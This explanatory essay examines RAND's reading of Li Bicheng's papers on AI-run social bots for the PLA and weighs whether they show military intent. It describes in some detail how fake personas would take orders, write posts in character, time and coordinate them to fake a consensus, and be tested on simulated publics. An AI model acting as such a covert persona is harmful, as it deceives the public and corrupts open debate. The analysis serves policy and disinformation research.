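# Li Bicheng's research on AI social bots and RAND's reading of it

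## Who is Li Bicheng, and what did RAND study?

Li Bicheng (李弼程) is a Chinese computer scientist who spent most of his career in research institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. He is now a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian university. Since at least 2016 he has published designs for steering public opinion online, including a network of social bots, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, October 2024) is a 183-page study of Li for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. It uses his papers to examine what the Chinese military wants from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Smith and colleagues write that generative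 AI "has finally delivered the technical capability to realize Li's early vision" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

That claim involves what Li designed, what the PLA wants, and what the PLA has. A journal article can show the first by itself. The other two require an argument that depends a good deal on who Li is and how RAND studied his work.

### Li's career

Most of the English-language information about Li's career comes from RAND. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) says that Li spent his entire career before Huaqiao at PLA research institutions and that he no longer claims a PLA affiliation. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, a TIME commentary by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), says he spent much of that career at "the People's Liberation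 Army's top information warfare research institute".

Smith and colleagues say Li moved to Huaqiao in 2016, and a paper from that year supports this. *Chinese Person Name Disambiguation Based on Two-Stage Clustering* (Zhou, Li and Tang, 2016) lists Li at Huaqiao's computer science institute and his two coauthors at the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute. The journal received the manuscript in May 2016 and published it in September.

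The four papers by Li that RAND cited in 2023 appeared in October 2016, June 2019, October 2020 and January 2023. So Li published all four from a civilian university, although he could have written the earliest in his old job. RAND calls him a "Chinese military researcher" and a "PLA-affiliated researcher" as shorthand for a career PLA scientist who has changed employer and kept up his old connections.

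Li is connected to the PLA through co-authors and money. In *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation*, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) judged that he "likely still maintains his PLA ties", based on the research he publishes with PLA organisations. One of his two co-authors on the June 2019 paper worked at Base 311, the PLA's unit for influence operations (organised efforts to change what a target public believes or does, often with the source hidden).

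The evidence on Li's funding is more mixed, though none of it shows that Li holds a post in the PLA. Marcellino and colleagues list two grants by number, both from the National Social Science Fund, a civilian state fund for academic research. Beauchamp-Mustafaga adds that Li continues to receive PLA funding. Another RAND commentary, *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI to Safeguard the 2024 Elections* (2023), links military funding to research from January 2023 on making machine-written text read more like natural human language.

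Opinion steering is also only part of what Li does. Huaqiao University lists seven of his papers on its page for him. Two are about telling apart people who share a name, two are about retrieving and sorting images, and one is about a technique called context-based value tracking. The remaining two concern "online public opinion struggle", and both appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. (The dates on the page are unreliable. It puts the October 2016 paper on opinion struggle in 2015, and does the same with the name-disambiguation paper, which the journal had not even received by then.)

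Sources differ on how important Li is. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino called him "the ultimate insider". RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), the newsletter item that announced the big study, said only that he "may be" the military's leading expert. Press coverage went further. In *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, an article for The Epoch Times, Yang (2024) described Li as "believed to be at least partly responsible for managing these campaigns". RAND's own wording in 2023, that he had "likely helped the PLA operationalize AI" for information warfare, was already an inference. The documented record shows only that he designs systems and writes about them.

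### The Chinese terms

Li writes in the vocabulary of Party propaganda and military theory. "Public opinion guidance" is the Party's name for steering what people say and think, at home or abroad. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, treats guidance as central to state propaganda and distinct from censorship as such. Besides removing posts, as a censor does, a guidance system has to write them and choose when and where they appear.

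Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has also applied the idea to foreign audiences. Marcellino and colleagues recount that in January 2019 he told the Party's leadership to study how AI could help collect, produce and distribute news, to guide opinion better. In May 2021 he said Beijing had improved the "guiding power" of its international opinion work.

"Public opinion struggle" is the more combative term because it implies an opponent. Yang traces its recent use to a 2013 speech in which Xi called for launching such a struggle and building "a strong cyber army". Li uses "struggle" in the title of his 2016 paper and "guidance" in the title of his 2019 paper, so a reader cannot tell from the word "guidance" alone whether he has Chinese or foreign users in mind.

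In the mid-2000s the PLA developed the "Three Warfares": psychological warfare, public opinion warfare and legal warfare. Work on social media fell under public opinion warfare, as "online public opinion warfare". According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a newer concept called "cognitive domain operations" has increasingly taken over since the late 2010s. He quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which says that it "combines psychological warfare with cyber operations to shape adversary behavior and decision making".

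The newer concept divides war into physical, information and cognitive domains. The reasoning is that surrender is a decision people make, so an army that can influence that decision directly may win with far less destruction. PLA writers include a wide range of things under the concept, even computers modelled on the human brain. The strand closest to Li's work is called "controlling the brain" and covers influence over how an adversary thinks and behaves.

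Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns against treating all this as settled doctrine. A group of PLA researchers, many of them specialists in influence operations, see the cognitive domain as the new focus of warfare, but this is not the official PLA view. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University gives a different list of new domains, including space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms does not define "cognitive domain", but it dates from 2011, before the phrase became popular.

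Base 311 is the only PLA operational unit publicly known to be dedicated to influence operations, and it has historically focused on Taiwan. Some of its staff publish under the name of the Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, which Marcellino and colleagues describe as a well-known front for the unit. In 2018 researchers from Base 311 published one article on the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need and another on how to run Facebook accounts. That autumn Taiwan's government accused the Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch that included Base 311, of using social media to interfere in the island's elections. Li's paper with a Base 311 co-author came out in June 2019.

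In 2024 the PLA broke up the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and information warfare. Its information warfare section became the PLA Cyberspace Force, and RAND's researchers expect the new force to speed up the use of AI in information warfare, The Washington Times reported. Base 311 presumably went to the new force. RAND's texts from 2023 and early 2024 use the old name because they predate the change.

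Besides the PLA, Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists the Party's Propaganda Department and United Front Work Department, the ministries of foreign affairs, state security and public security, and the Cyberspace Administration as likely to be involved in online influence operations. He assumes the PLA is among the more capable of these bodies, partly because it is technically sophisticated and partly because outsiders are rarely able to attribute an operation to it. The second reason is weak, since outsiders would also attribute few operations to the PLA if it ran few.

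### RAND's three texts

RAND published the first text in September 2023 in its "Perspective" series, which carries expert views on current policy issues. William Marcellino, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao and Jackson Smith drafted it in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and updated it lightly in May. They focus mainly on the technology and divide social media manipulation into three generations. In the first, crude bots post text that people have written. The second adds early machine learning, with low-quality fake videos and somewhat more lifelike accounts. In the third, generative AI writes tailored posts in bulk and may run the accounts too.

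Their chief worry is astroturfing, the use of fake or paid accounts to make a view look widely and spontaneously held. They think generative AI makes individual messages only slightly better but makes the accounts posting them much more convincing, because an account can now share details of a believable everyday life between its political posts. China is their example of a state that might exploit this, and Li is their example within the Chinese case, covered in about two pages under the heading "PRC Intent Illustration". They introduce his 2019 design as a match for the threat they have already described, so in this first text he illustrates a thesis they had reached independently of his work.

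The second text is Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 1 February 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He spoke for himself, and RAND does not count testimony as a research publication. The testimony surveys what PLA researchers had written about generative AI and finds that they had paid it little attention until March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. It again uses Li as a case study, this time to show how ready the PLA probably is to adopt the technology.

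The full study, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino, Kieran Green and Sale Lilly, followed on 1 October 2024. Unlike the earlier publication, it is mostly about Li. After an introduction, it traces how the Party came to embrace manipulation of foreign social media in three phases: renewed zeal for propaganda from 2013 to 2016, early experiments in 2017 and 2018, and a "full embrace" from 2019 to 2023. It then covers Li's career, his funding and his move in 2016. Two chapters examine the system he proposed and its technical merits, and another covers what else his papers reveal, such as the shortcomings he sees in China's existing operations. The last chapter before the findings compares him with other Chinese writers.

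According to Yang's press article, RAND's researchers drew on more than 220 articles by Li in Chinese academic journals and more than 20 in English from international conferences. By comparison, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed just over 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers for their RAND study of the PLA's wider plans for AI.

### Inputs instead of outputs

Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that most research on Chinese influence operations studies what he calls outputs, the accounts and posts that have already been detected. He regards this as "incomplete and retrospective", an attempt to infer intentions from observed behaviour. He prefers to study inputs, meaning the strategy, planning and technical development that precede an operation, as Chinese authors describe them.

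A 2023 report from Meta, the owner of Facebook, illustrates what researchers can and cannot learn from an operation's outputs. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino summarise it, Meta had found a pro-Beijing network with more than half a million followers, which had bought about $3,000 worth of advertisements and relied on click farms in Vietnam and Brazil. People still seemed to be running it, and it had achieved little. But Meta could count only the accounts it had found, and those were likely to be the clumsier ones. Tracing a network to a particular Chinese agency is harder still, and a network's past posts are a poor guide to what its operators are building next.

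Journal articles help with these gaps. They give names, employers, dates and often grant numbers, and they include technical detail that no operator would post on Facebook. They can also appear early. Li described his network of AI-run accounts in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

Journal articles don't show whether anyone acted on the research, because classified work, orders, budgets and training schedules don't appear in them. Academics everywhere publish designs that nobody builds, for reasons such as promotion and the next grant. A lack of articles is just as hard to interpret. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found few articles on generative AI by researchers in the Strategic Support Force, and took this as one sign that the PLA might not be moving towards development. But he also allowed that the lack of direct evidence of adoption could simply reflect the limits of open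 sources.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga also wrote RAND's 2023 study of Chinese psychological warfare, using the same kind of material, including military books and journals, press reports and patent filings. He conceded that none of his sources was "singularly authoritative" and relied on their combined weight. That defence is weaker for a collection of papers by one man. Li's 240 articles are excellent evidence of what he thinks and how his thinking changed, but they are closer to a single source on what the PLA thinks. This makes the 2024 study's comparison with other Chinese writers more important than its place near the end suggests.

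## What system do Li's papers propose, and how would it work?

Li published the design across four papers. A 2016 paper outlines a whole organisation for contesting opinion online. A 2019 paper describes the software behind a single fake account, a 2020 paper connects that software to a command centre, and a January 2023 paper covers the emotional tone of the text. English-language readers know all four mainly through RAND's summaries and translations.

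### The 2016 model

*Model for a System of Online Public Opinion Struggle and Countermeasures* came out in October 2016, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's citation. In it, Li called on the PLA to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", which Marcellino and colleagues regard as the cornerstones of social media manipulation. Unlike deception, which relies on falsehoods, guidance can also use true statements.

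The Washington Times describes Li's larger system more fully, but does not say which of his papers the description comes from. An "online public opinion struggle command and control center" runs the system. One part monitors opinion online and blocks hostile content. Another produces material for particular audiences, which Li calls "ammunition" and which can combine text, images and sound, including an imitation of a particular person's voice. A third sends this material out through forums, email, text messages, messaging apps, Chinese microblogs and foreign platforms such as Facebook and X. This is probably the early model, because the centre's name uses the word "struggle", as the title of the 2016 paper does, while the titles of the 2019 and 2020 papers use "guidance".

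Li wrote another article on the subject for the same journal. The Huaqiao University page dates it to 2016, and its title translates roughly as "Integrated joint operations across all domains in online public opinion struggle". "Joint operations" is the military term for several branches fighting as one force, so the title suggests that Li already saw opinion work as a job for more than one specialist unit.

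Social bots are a small part of a scheme this size. In 2019 Li turned to the bots themselves.

### What was wrong with the existing accounts

In *Intelligent Agent Model for Online Public Opinion Guidance* (June 2019), Li, Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao complain that existing "post generation is mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences". The posts have no individuality, so people easily recognise them as fake and platforms delete them. Marcellino and colleagues similarly observe that investigators have often caught Russian and Chinese bot networks because the accounts repeat the same content.

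China's usual alternative was to pay people to post. These pro-government commenters are nicknamed the "50 Cent Army", from the belief that they earned half a yuan per post. People write more convincingly than crude bots, but the cost rises with every post. According to Yang, Li wrote in 2023 that artificial posting was still inefficient and reliant on human labour. He wanted AI to replace the commenters and so help win "the public opinion advantage in future informationized wars".

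Li needed software that could publish many posts while making each account look like a different person. He proposed giving each persona its own program, an "intelligent agent". In 2019 computer scientists used that phrase for any program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, and it did not yet imply a large language model (LLM).

### The five functions of an agent

Marcellino and colleagues list five things that each agent in the 2019 model has to do:

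1. Receive an order from a command centre, along with a report on the current state of opinion.
2. Choose a text-generation model that suits the topic, style and emotional tone of the order, and use it to write posts in character.
3. Change the timing and method of its interventions as opinion online changes.
4. Publish the posts, keeping to the habits of its persona.
5. Coordinate with the other agents.

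The persona appears in this list twice, once in how the agent writes and once in how it behaves. Both are necessary because an account that writes like a retired teacher but posts every ninety seconds through the night is not believable.

Coordination makes a set of fake people look like a consensus. It is also the hardest function to get right, because the agents have to agree without seeming alike. If they all join a discussion within the same few minutes, varying their prose will hardly help to disguise them.

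The list takes the accounts for granted. It does not cover opening them or keeping a platform from closing them.

The Washington Times attributes to Li a much broader set of tasks for social bots than that of the 2019 agent, which only has to read the situation report it receives and act on its order. The broader tasks include predicting the attributes of "artificial users", analysing those users' social networks and burying an opponent's useful information under redundant content. The newspaper does not date the passage. If it is Li's, he wanted bots to gather intelligence as well as to post.

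### One order, from the command centre to a website

Li wrote the October 2020 paper with Xiong Yao, Huang Tao and Pan Le. Its English title is *Simulation Deduction Model and System Construction for Intelligent Online Public Opinion Guidance*. "Deduction" is an awkward translation of *tuiyan*, which also means playing out a wargame. The title therefore describes a way to rehearse a campaign as well as run one.

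Marcellino and colleagues adapted a flow chart from this paper, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga reproduced it in his testimony. The chart's two inputs are a stock of trained text models and orders from superiors. Suppose, for example, that the command centre wants people in a port city to welcome a new ferry terminal.

Engineers train the text models before any order arrives. The command centre then sends a situation report (most people on the local forums are worried about noise) and an order (reassure them). The order sets a theme (the terminal), a tone (calm) and a style (chatty). The system uses these settings to select a model, which writes the posts. One persona owns a café by the harbour and looks forward to more customers. Another commutes across the bay and is tired of the drive.

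A separate part of the system works out when and how to intervene. It might hold the café owner back until somebody else mentions local business. A final stage combines the posts with the schedule, coordinates the personas and sends the posts to various websites. If people on the forums then stop worrying about noise and start worrying about cost, the next situation report reflects this, and the agents adjust.

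Most of the difficulty is in the part of the chart labelled "Guidance Timing and Method Adaptive Selection". To adapt, the software needs to measure whether its earlier posts changed anyone's mind. Likes and replies are easy to count but are poor evidence of persuasion, because they may come from people who already agreed, and people who were persuaded may not respond.

### The 2023 paper on emotion

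The January 2023 paper, by Li and Gong, is much narrower and deals with one part of the writing function, the requirement that posts carry the emotional tone of the order. According to Marcellino and colleagues, it aimed to improve a language model's use of emotion so that its synthetic text would be more convincing.

Li and Gong used a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. BERT learned language by guessing missing words from the words on both sides. That makes it good at classifying a text, for example as angry or pleased, but less well suited to writing one. The GPT models behind ChatGPT learned to predict the next word, which is much closer to writing. Li and Gong presumably did most of their work before ChatGPT was released, because their paper appeared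 about two months afterward.

Li was concerned with the number of posts as well as their tone. In a 2023 article quoted by The Washington Times, he wrote that opinion guidance now required "automatically generating a large number of posts". He seems to have written less about tailoring posts to individual readers. Smith and colleagues' study has about three pages of additional details on text generation and less than a page of "some details" on tailoring content to specific users.

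### The six steps and the people in charge

The five functions describe a single agent. Yang also reports a six-step process for a whole campaign, which she presents alongside Li's 2023 work. The first three steps are to find and acquire key information, choose suitable media, and produce content for each platform. The last three are to pick the timing and manner of delivery, spread the message through several sources until it becomes a "hot spot", and keep shaping the surrounding discussion to extend its influence.

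The steps on content and delivery match what the agents do. Finding information and choosing media presumably happen before an agent receives its order. Creating a hot spot is the intended result of the agents' coordination, but it also depends on real users and the platform's ranking system, which Li does not control.

The Washington Times calls the same six steps "the PLA plan", whereas Yang attributes them to Li. Yang's attribution is safer, because Li is a professor who set out the steps in a journal, and they remain a proposal until someone with authority adopts them.

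The Washington Times says that AI would reduce or eliminate the human labour in the system, and that people would still oversee it. In the 2019 model, orders come from the command centre, so people would presumably choose the aims while the agents handle wording and timing.

"Oversight" could mean that somebody reads every post before it goes out, checks only a sample, or reads none beforehand. Reading every post would limit the system to the speed of its human readers and lose much of the saving. If nobody checks a post, an agent could publish something embarrassing or politically unacceptable that nobody ordered.

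### RAND's technical evaluation

Marcellino and colleagues place Li's 2023 paper in the second of their three generations of social media manipulation, which relies on early machine learning. Bots of that generation could fill their posts and profiles with material from the internet, be active at plausible times of day and interact with people a little. They could not hold a convincing conversation, so operators had to choose between cheap accounts and believable ones.

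This classification is based on Li's use of BERT, which predates the generative models that define the third generation, although his ambitions were already a generation ahead of his tools.

Marcellino and colleagues credit Li with accurately predicting the AI capability that a convincing network of personas would need. That credit is fair, but Li was not the only one to foresee it. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early LLM, in February 2019, and held back the full version partly because it feared people would use it to fake content online.

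An LLM can do the writing. Marcellino and colleagues asked ChatGPT for five tweets from fans of NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, in Southern American English, and got plausible results without further training. They add that about five sample posts can improve the output dramatically, and that a hundred labelled examples may be enough to fine-tune a model to imitate a particular person or type of person. Using an LLM makes Li's design much simpler. His 2020 system trains a set of models and selects one to fit each order, while an LLM can switch from the café owner to the commuter when its instructions change.

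In 2023, RAND was more cautious about timing, publishing and coordination, and wrote only that LLMs "may" be able to help. RAND argued that an LLM can plan a course of action, try it, revise it and decide when it has finished, so it could control a system as well as write for it. Some of that caution is now out of date, because LLM-based agents routinely carry out long tasks of this kind. The remaining function, receiving the order, doesn't need AI.

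In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US commission that even the original ChatGPT would be "more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs". Yang quotes the full RAND study from that October as concluding that "current LLM technology is sufficient" to run Li's automated guidance system.

This judgement is convincing as far as writing is concerned. Social media posts are short, which suits a machine that might be detected in a longer exchange. Marcellino and colleagues make this point too, but add that believable content is not enough for a successful campaign, though it is necessary, because people may not care about it. An LLM may therefore be able to operate Li's system without making it persuasive.

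The accounts are another weak point. Marcellino and colleagues say that obtaining fake accounts has never been much of an obstacle, and that generative AI doesn't change how it is done. Later in the same paper, they suggest that accounts may become the new limiting factor once text is easy to produce, and they urge platforms to make new accounts harder to open. Both statements can be true, but the later one matters more for Li's design, which needs a separate, durable account for every persona.

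### How much of this did Li build?

The text generator is the clearest example of something Li built. He and Gong worked with an actual model and tried to improve its output. This is ordinary computer science, and it covers part of one of the proposed system's five functions.

The rest of the proposal is a system design. Marcellino and colleagues call the 2019 work a "model", meaning a plan of the parts and how they fit together, and they present the 2020 work as a diagram. Neither they nor Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports a trial in which several agents took an order, wrote posts and coordinated with each other. The 2020 title includes the phrase "system construction", but Chinese engineering papers use it for both designs and finished software, so the title doesn't show whether the system was built.

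Li's architecture can still be valuable because its parts can be replaced. He specified in 2019 what the text generator had to do, and an engineer could now use the much better generators that other groups developed independently three years later. Timing and coordination may not be replaceable in the same way, because how well they work depends on how real people and platforms respond, which can't be determined from the design alone.

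### Testing on a simulated public

Researchers in Li's field propose to address the problem of measuring posts' effects by testing them on a simulated public first. Yang reports that Party-sponsored researchers are developing a simulated environment, or "supernetwork", to see whether AI-generated content moves opinion in the intended direction. According to the RAND study, the simulation uses real-world data, cognitive science and network modelling.

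Chinese opinion researchers were using the word by 2012, when Liu, Li Qianqian and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences set out a supernetwork model in *基于超网络的社会舆论形成及应用研究* ("The formation of public opinion based on supernetworks, and its application"). They complained that research on guiding opinion was mostly descriptive and offered nothing anyone could measure or evaluate, while research on how opinion spreads used plenty of network mathematics but had little connection to real events.

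Their supernetwork combines several networks, as separate layers for social ties, psychology, the environment and opinions, with rules for how the layers affect each other. In the ferry example, news of a higher ticket price would enter through the environment layer and make some simulated residents anxious. Their anxiety would change the opinions they express, and those opinions would reach their friends through the social ties. A researcher could simulate the same week with and without the café owner's posts and compare the results.

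Liu and colleagues' paper is a theoretical foundation, the first in a series on managing society online, and its four layers may not be the ones in the environment that RAND describes. But the general method is weak because the simulated residents change their minds according to rules that the researchers wrote. If the rules make people follow the majority, a network of fake accounts will look effective, whatever real residents would do. Real-world data can correct some of this, but only if it records what changed people's opinions. Marcellino and colleagues admit that the evidence on what changes opinions is unclear, and they cite research finding that manipulation campaigns do not change strongly held ones.

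Researchers have since used LLMs to build the artificial public in a different way. *Towards Efficient Optimization of Multi-Agent Social Simulation*, a January 2026 paper listed on Beihang University's research site, presents a system called SITGNet. It fills a "digital social sandbox" with LLM-driven agents, each with its own profile and memories, and uses them to evaluate strategies for guiding opinion through text. LLMs can therefore simulate both the personas who post in Li's design and the public who read their posts.

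The system's stated purpose is governance. The 2026 paper presents misinformation and extreme emotions as threats to "mainstream values" and public trust, and argues that researchers have concentrated on detecting bad content when they should also work on guiding opinion proactively. Governance is a different aim from winning an "online public opinion struggle", but the technique would serve either one, because the sandbox estimates how far a text shifts simulated opinion, and both true and false texts can shift it.

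## How does RAND argue from the papers to PLA intent, and does the argument hold?

RAND's researchers argue that the PLA means to use generative AI to manipulate people on social media. They don't lay the argument out step by step, but their texts together amount to this:

1. Li works within the PLA's influence research. He has a co-author from Base 311, PLA funding and a military journal that publishes him.
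2. His papers are designs for deceiving people online.
3. Other PLA authors want the same thing.
4. The Party's leaders have asked for it.
5. Therefore the PLA intends to use generative AI in this way.

Each of the first four steps is at least partly true, but they are about what particular people want or say, while the conclusion is about what the PLA intends as an institution. An army intends something, in the ordinary sense, when someone with authority has chosen it.

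### Li's standing in the PLA

One objection to reading PLA intent into Li's papers is that he holds a civilian post and the grants that Marcellino and colleagues identify come from a civilian fund. They and Beauchamp-Mustafaga respond in footnotes that he still has PLA co-authors and funding.

Li's articles in the PLA journal *National Defense Technology* add less evidence of PLA intent than they might seem to, because the journal also publishes civilians. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published there, presented a language model for military intelligence work, and four of the six researchers worked at universities outside the PLA.

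The co-author from Base 311 is better evidence, because it means someone from the PLA's own influence unit helped write the paper that describes the bots. Marcellino and colleagues go further and take the co-authorship as a sign of Li's "special importance within the PLA", which is a lot to infer from one paper. Somebody at the unit thought the work worth joining, but the unit's commanders may never have read it.

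### Are the targets Chinese or foreign?

Li's papers are certainly about deception, since he asked for better "online information deception" in 2016, but it is harder to tell whom he wanted to deceive.

"Guidance" is a common term in Chinese domestic politics. Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED* (2025) describes a guidance system that tightly controls the media and fills social platforms with approved views. PLA authors use the word this way too. In *Review of Online Public Opinions on Military Affairs and Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues call for stronger regulation of military information online, which China can impose only on platforms it controls.

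A proposal from the Sichuan Police College closely resembles Li's system. Chen reports in *China's internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media* that Shao Lei and his colleagues found that bots were wearing out the human censors who watch WeChat and Weibo. They suggested that the authorities deploy large numbers of their own bots in response, or even create AI-driven opinion leaders. So a Chinese official could want Li's software for purely domestic use.

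"Struggle" doesn't settle the matter either. CSET's *A Different Kind of Army* quotes an instruction to pro-government internet commentators to "implement the online ideological struggle", which they do by liking and forwarding posts on Weibo and Chinese forums. On the other hand, GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, used "guidance" in a sales pitch covering Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's disputes with the United States. (The pitch is among the internal documents whose leak to Vanderbilt University researchers Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).)

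RAND therefore needs evidence beyond the vocabulary, and it has some. Li's list of delivery channels includes Facebook and X as well as Weibo. The Washington Times reports that in articles from 2019 and 2020 he quoted Wang Danna, a Chinese intelligence official, on opinion warfare in US presidential elections. He also wrote that the West was waging an "online ideological offensive toward China". His complaint that platforms delete clumsy fake posts fits foreign sites a little better, since Weibo has less reason to look for accounts that praise the government.

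The newspaper also reports that Hu Huaping, one of Li's two co-authors on the 2019 paper, studied how social media affected Donald Trump's first impeachment. In its full study, quoted by the newspaper, RAND calls it "clear" that Hu was working on content tailored to American political debate. But the newspaper describes Hu only as analyzing that debate, not as writing posts for it.

Li very probably had foreign platforms in mind as well as Chinese ones, which is enough to support RAND's second premise. But because he was also interested in Chinese platforms, support for his research, especially from a civilian fund, could reflect an interest in managing opinion within China.

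Some of the foreign detail in English accounts of Li's work doesn't come from Li. In the TIME commentary, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino write that Li's agents could shape consensus on matters such as China's handling of COVID-19. That example is theirs, since Li's paper came out in June 2019, months before the pandemic.

### Where the chatty personas come from

The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* says that in 2019 Li outlined a more specific plan, in which AI personas would post mostly about everyday life and occasionally slip in propaganda.

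Nothing in RAND's summary of the 2019 paper matches this. Li's agents have personalities and habits, but their five functions all concern carrying out an order, and none involves small talk. The everyday chat appears on the first page of Marcellino and colleagues' paper, where they ask the reader to imagine an online friend who posts about a restaurant, the dog and a birthday party, and sometimes about politics. They made up this friend to explain astroturfing in general.

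The Chinese source for the tactic is the 2018 guide to Facebook by two researchers from Base 311. As Marcellino and colleagues summarise it, the guide recommends joining existing communities, taking part in harmless conversations without attracting much attention, and introducing political messages when the time is right. Their summary doesn't mention AI.

The Diplomat seems to have merged all three. RAND made this easy by writing that Li's model "matches the threat we have outlined above". The Diplomat also says PLA writings "openly advocate" something called "social-media manipulation 3.0", which is RAND's own label for the third generation of the technology.

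The mistake matters for the argument about intent because it suggests that one military-linked scientist published the entire plan in 2019. The separate pieces are still suggestive, since Li's co-author came from the unit that had produced the Facebook guide the year before, and someone could easily have connected the two ideas.

### What other PLA authors want

Li's papers alone would give RAND very little evidence of PLA intent. The best support comes from four researchers at Base 311, the unit that would presumably use the technology. In 2018 they urged the PLA to speed up work on propaganda technology for social platforms, on synthetic voices and on tracking the mood of internet users.

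In 2022 Long Yameng and Zhou Yang argued in *Military Correspondent*, a military journalism magazine, that China must "have the courage to use social bots". They wanted the bots to drown out an enemy's social network by bombarding it with information. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds at least two articles by PLA researchers that explicitly call for the PLA to adopt social bots.

Articles about generative AI followed in 2023. The closest to Li's design is an April article by Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors, which describes more or less Li's 2019 agent with a better text generator. The article argues that bots based on ChatGPT could have personalities and political leanings, reply to other users and keep up long conversations, and that they would be better hidden than human commenters. Zhou is a leading researcher at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that supplies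 command systems to the PLA.

In June, Chen Changxiao and three co-authors argued that ChatGPT would make offensive operations in the cognitive domain more covert. They also discussed "precision cognitive attacks", in which software works out an individual's preferences and sends that person tailored material. A writer in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, thought GPT-3 and emotional AI were much better suited than deepfakes to social bots and opinion guidance, because they could learn a person's style.

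There are fewer independent sources here than articles, because Zhou published much the same text again in July 2023, and so did Chen with one of his co-authors.

RAND also reports sceptical views. One *PLA Daily* article from 2023 described full military use of generative AI as "relatively far away", citing a lack of relevant training data and commanders' distrust of models they can't inspect. Another pointed to the difficulty of puns and historical allusions. Beauchamp-Mustafaga replies that the PLA has long complained about its staff's poor foreign languages and weak grasp of other cultures, so even an imperfect model would be an improvement. This is a good argument that such a model would be useful, but it doesn't show what the PLA has decided.

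The same writer sometimes expresses both enthusiasm and scepticism about generative AI. In March 2023 Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, published an article called "How Should We View ChatGPT?". Marcellino and colleagues quote his prediction that the military will "inevitably" apply the technology, with fake news and fake emails among the possible uses. Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes the same article's warning that generative AI "should neither be underestimated nor overestimated". Hu evidently held both views, which is reasonable, but neither remark describes a plan to use the technology.

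A larger difficulty is that much of this literature is about the United States. PLA researchers widely believe that Washington is building, or already using, generative AI to undermine the Party. An author who describes how such an attack would work may want to defend against it, copy it, or both.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga answers that PLA writings commonly focus on threats, and that this "should not be exculpatory". He adds that Chinese authors often use the American threat to justify their own side's efforts. Long and Zhou do this when they open their call for bots by accusing Western countries of smearing China.

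He is right that a defensive tone doesn't rule out intent. But if an article that calls for bots is evidence of intent, and an article that warns about American bots is compatible with intent, it is hard to say what a PLA author could write that would count against it. Explicit calls to act, like Long and Zhou's, are better evidence than general discussions of ChatGPT because they would be less likely to appear if the PLA had no such intent, but there are far fewer of them.

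A 2021 study by researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force raises a similar problem. They trained models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians and used them to predict the views of 20 senators and governors. They said they wanted to help intelligence analysts assess political inclinations in the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga believes the research "appears specifically targeted" at finding politicians for China to support or oppose. It could serve that purpose, but the stated aim fits ordinary diplomacy just as well, because any foreign ministry would like to know which senators are friendly.

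Finally, these authors don't speak for the PLA. They are enthusiastic about the cognitive domain, but it was not official doctrine when Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, similarly warns that its sources do not necessarily represent official PLA policy.

### What the leadership has asked for

Xi has asked for AI that helps guide opinion and for propaganda that persuades foreigners. RAND reads the two requests together, and it is reasonable to think the PLA, as the Party's army, would want to satisfy both.

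However, Xi's 2019 remarks were about news, and the Party's media interpreted them that way. According to Marcellino and colleagues, state outlets set up "AI editorial departments" that mostly edited video automatically. The official news agency had already produced artificial presenters in 2018. All of this was propaganda published under the state's own name. A covert network of fake citizens would serve the same general goal, but Xi did not call for one in his published remarks.

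In October 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. In its commentary the following month, RAND responded, "China is lying," and cited reports of China-linked accounts already using AI-made images and presenters. Those reports are good reason to distrust the pledge, but the commentary doesn't tie the accounts to the PLA.

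### From a wish to a decision

Li published his main designs between 2016 and 2020, and even his 2023 paper relied on an older kind of model. His papers show that he wanted software to do a particular job. The PLA would have to decide separately whether to use an LLM for that job, which brings costs and risks that Li had no reason to consider in 2019.

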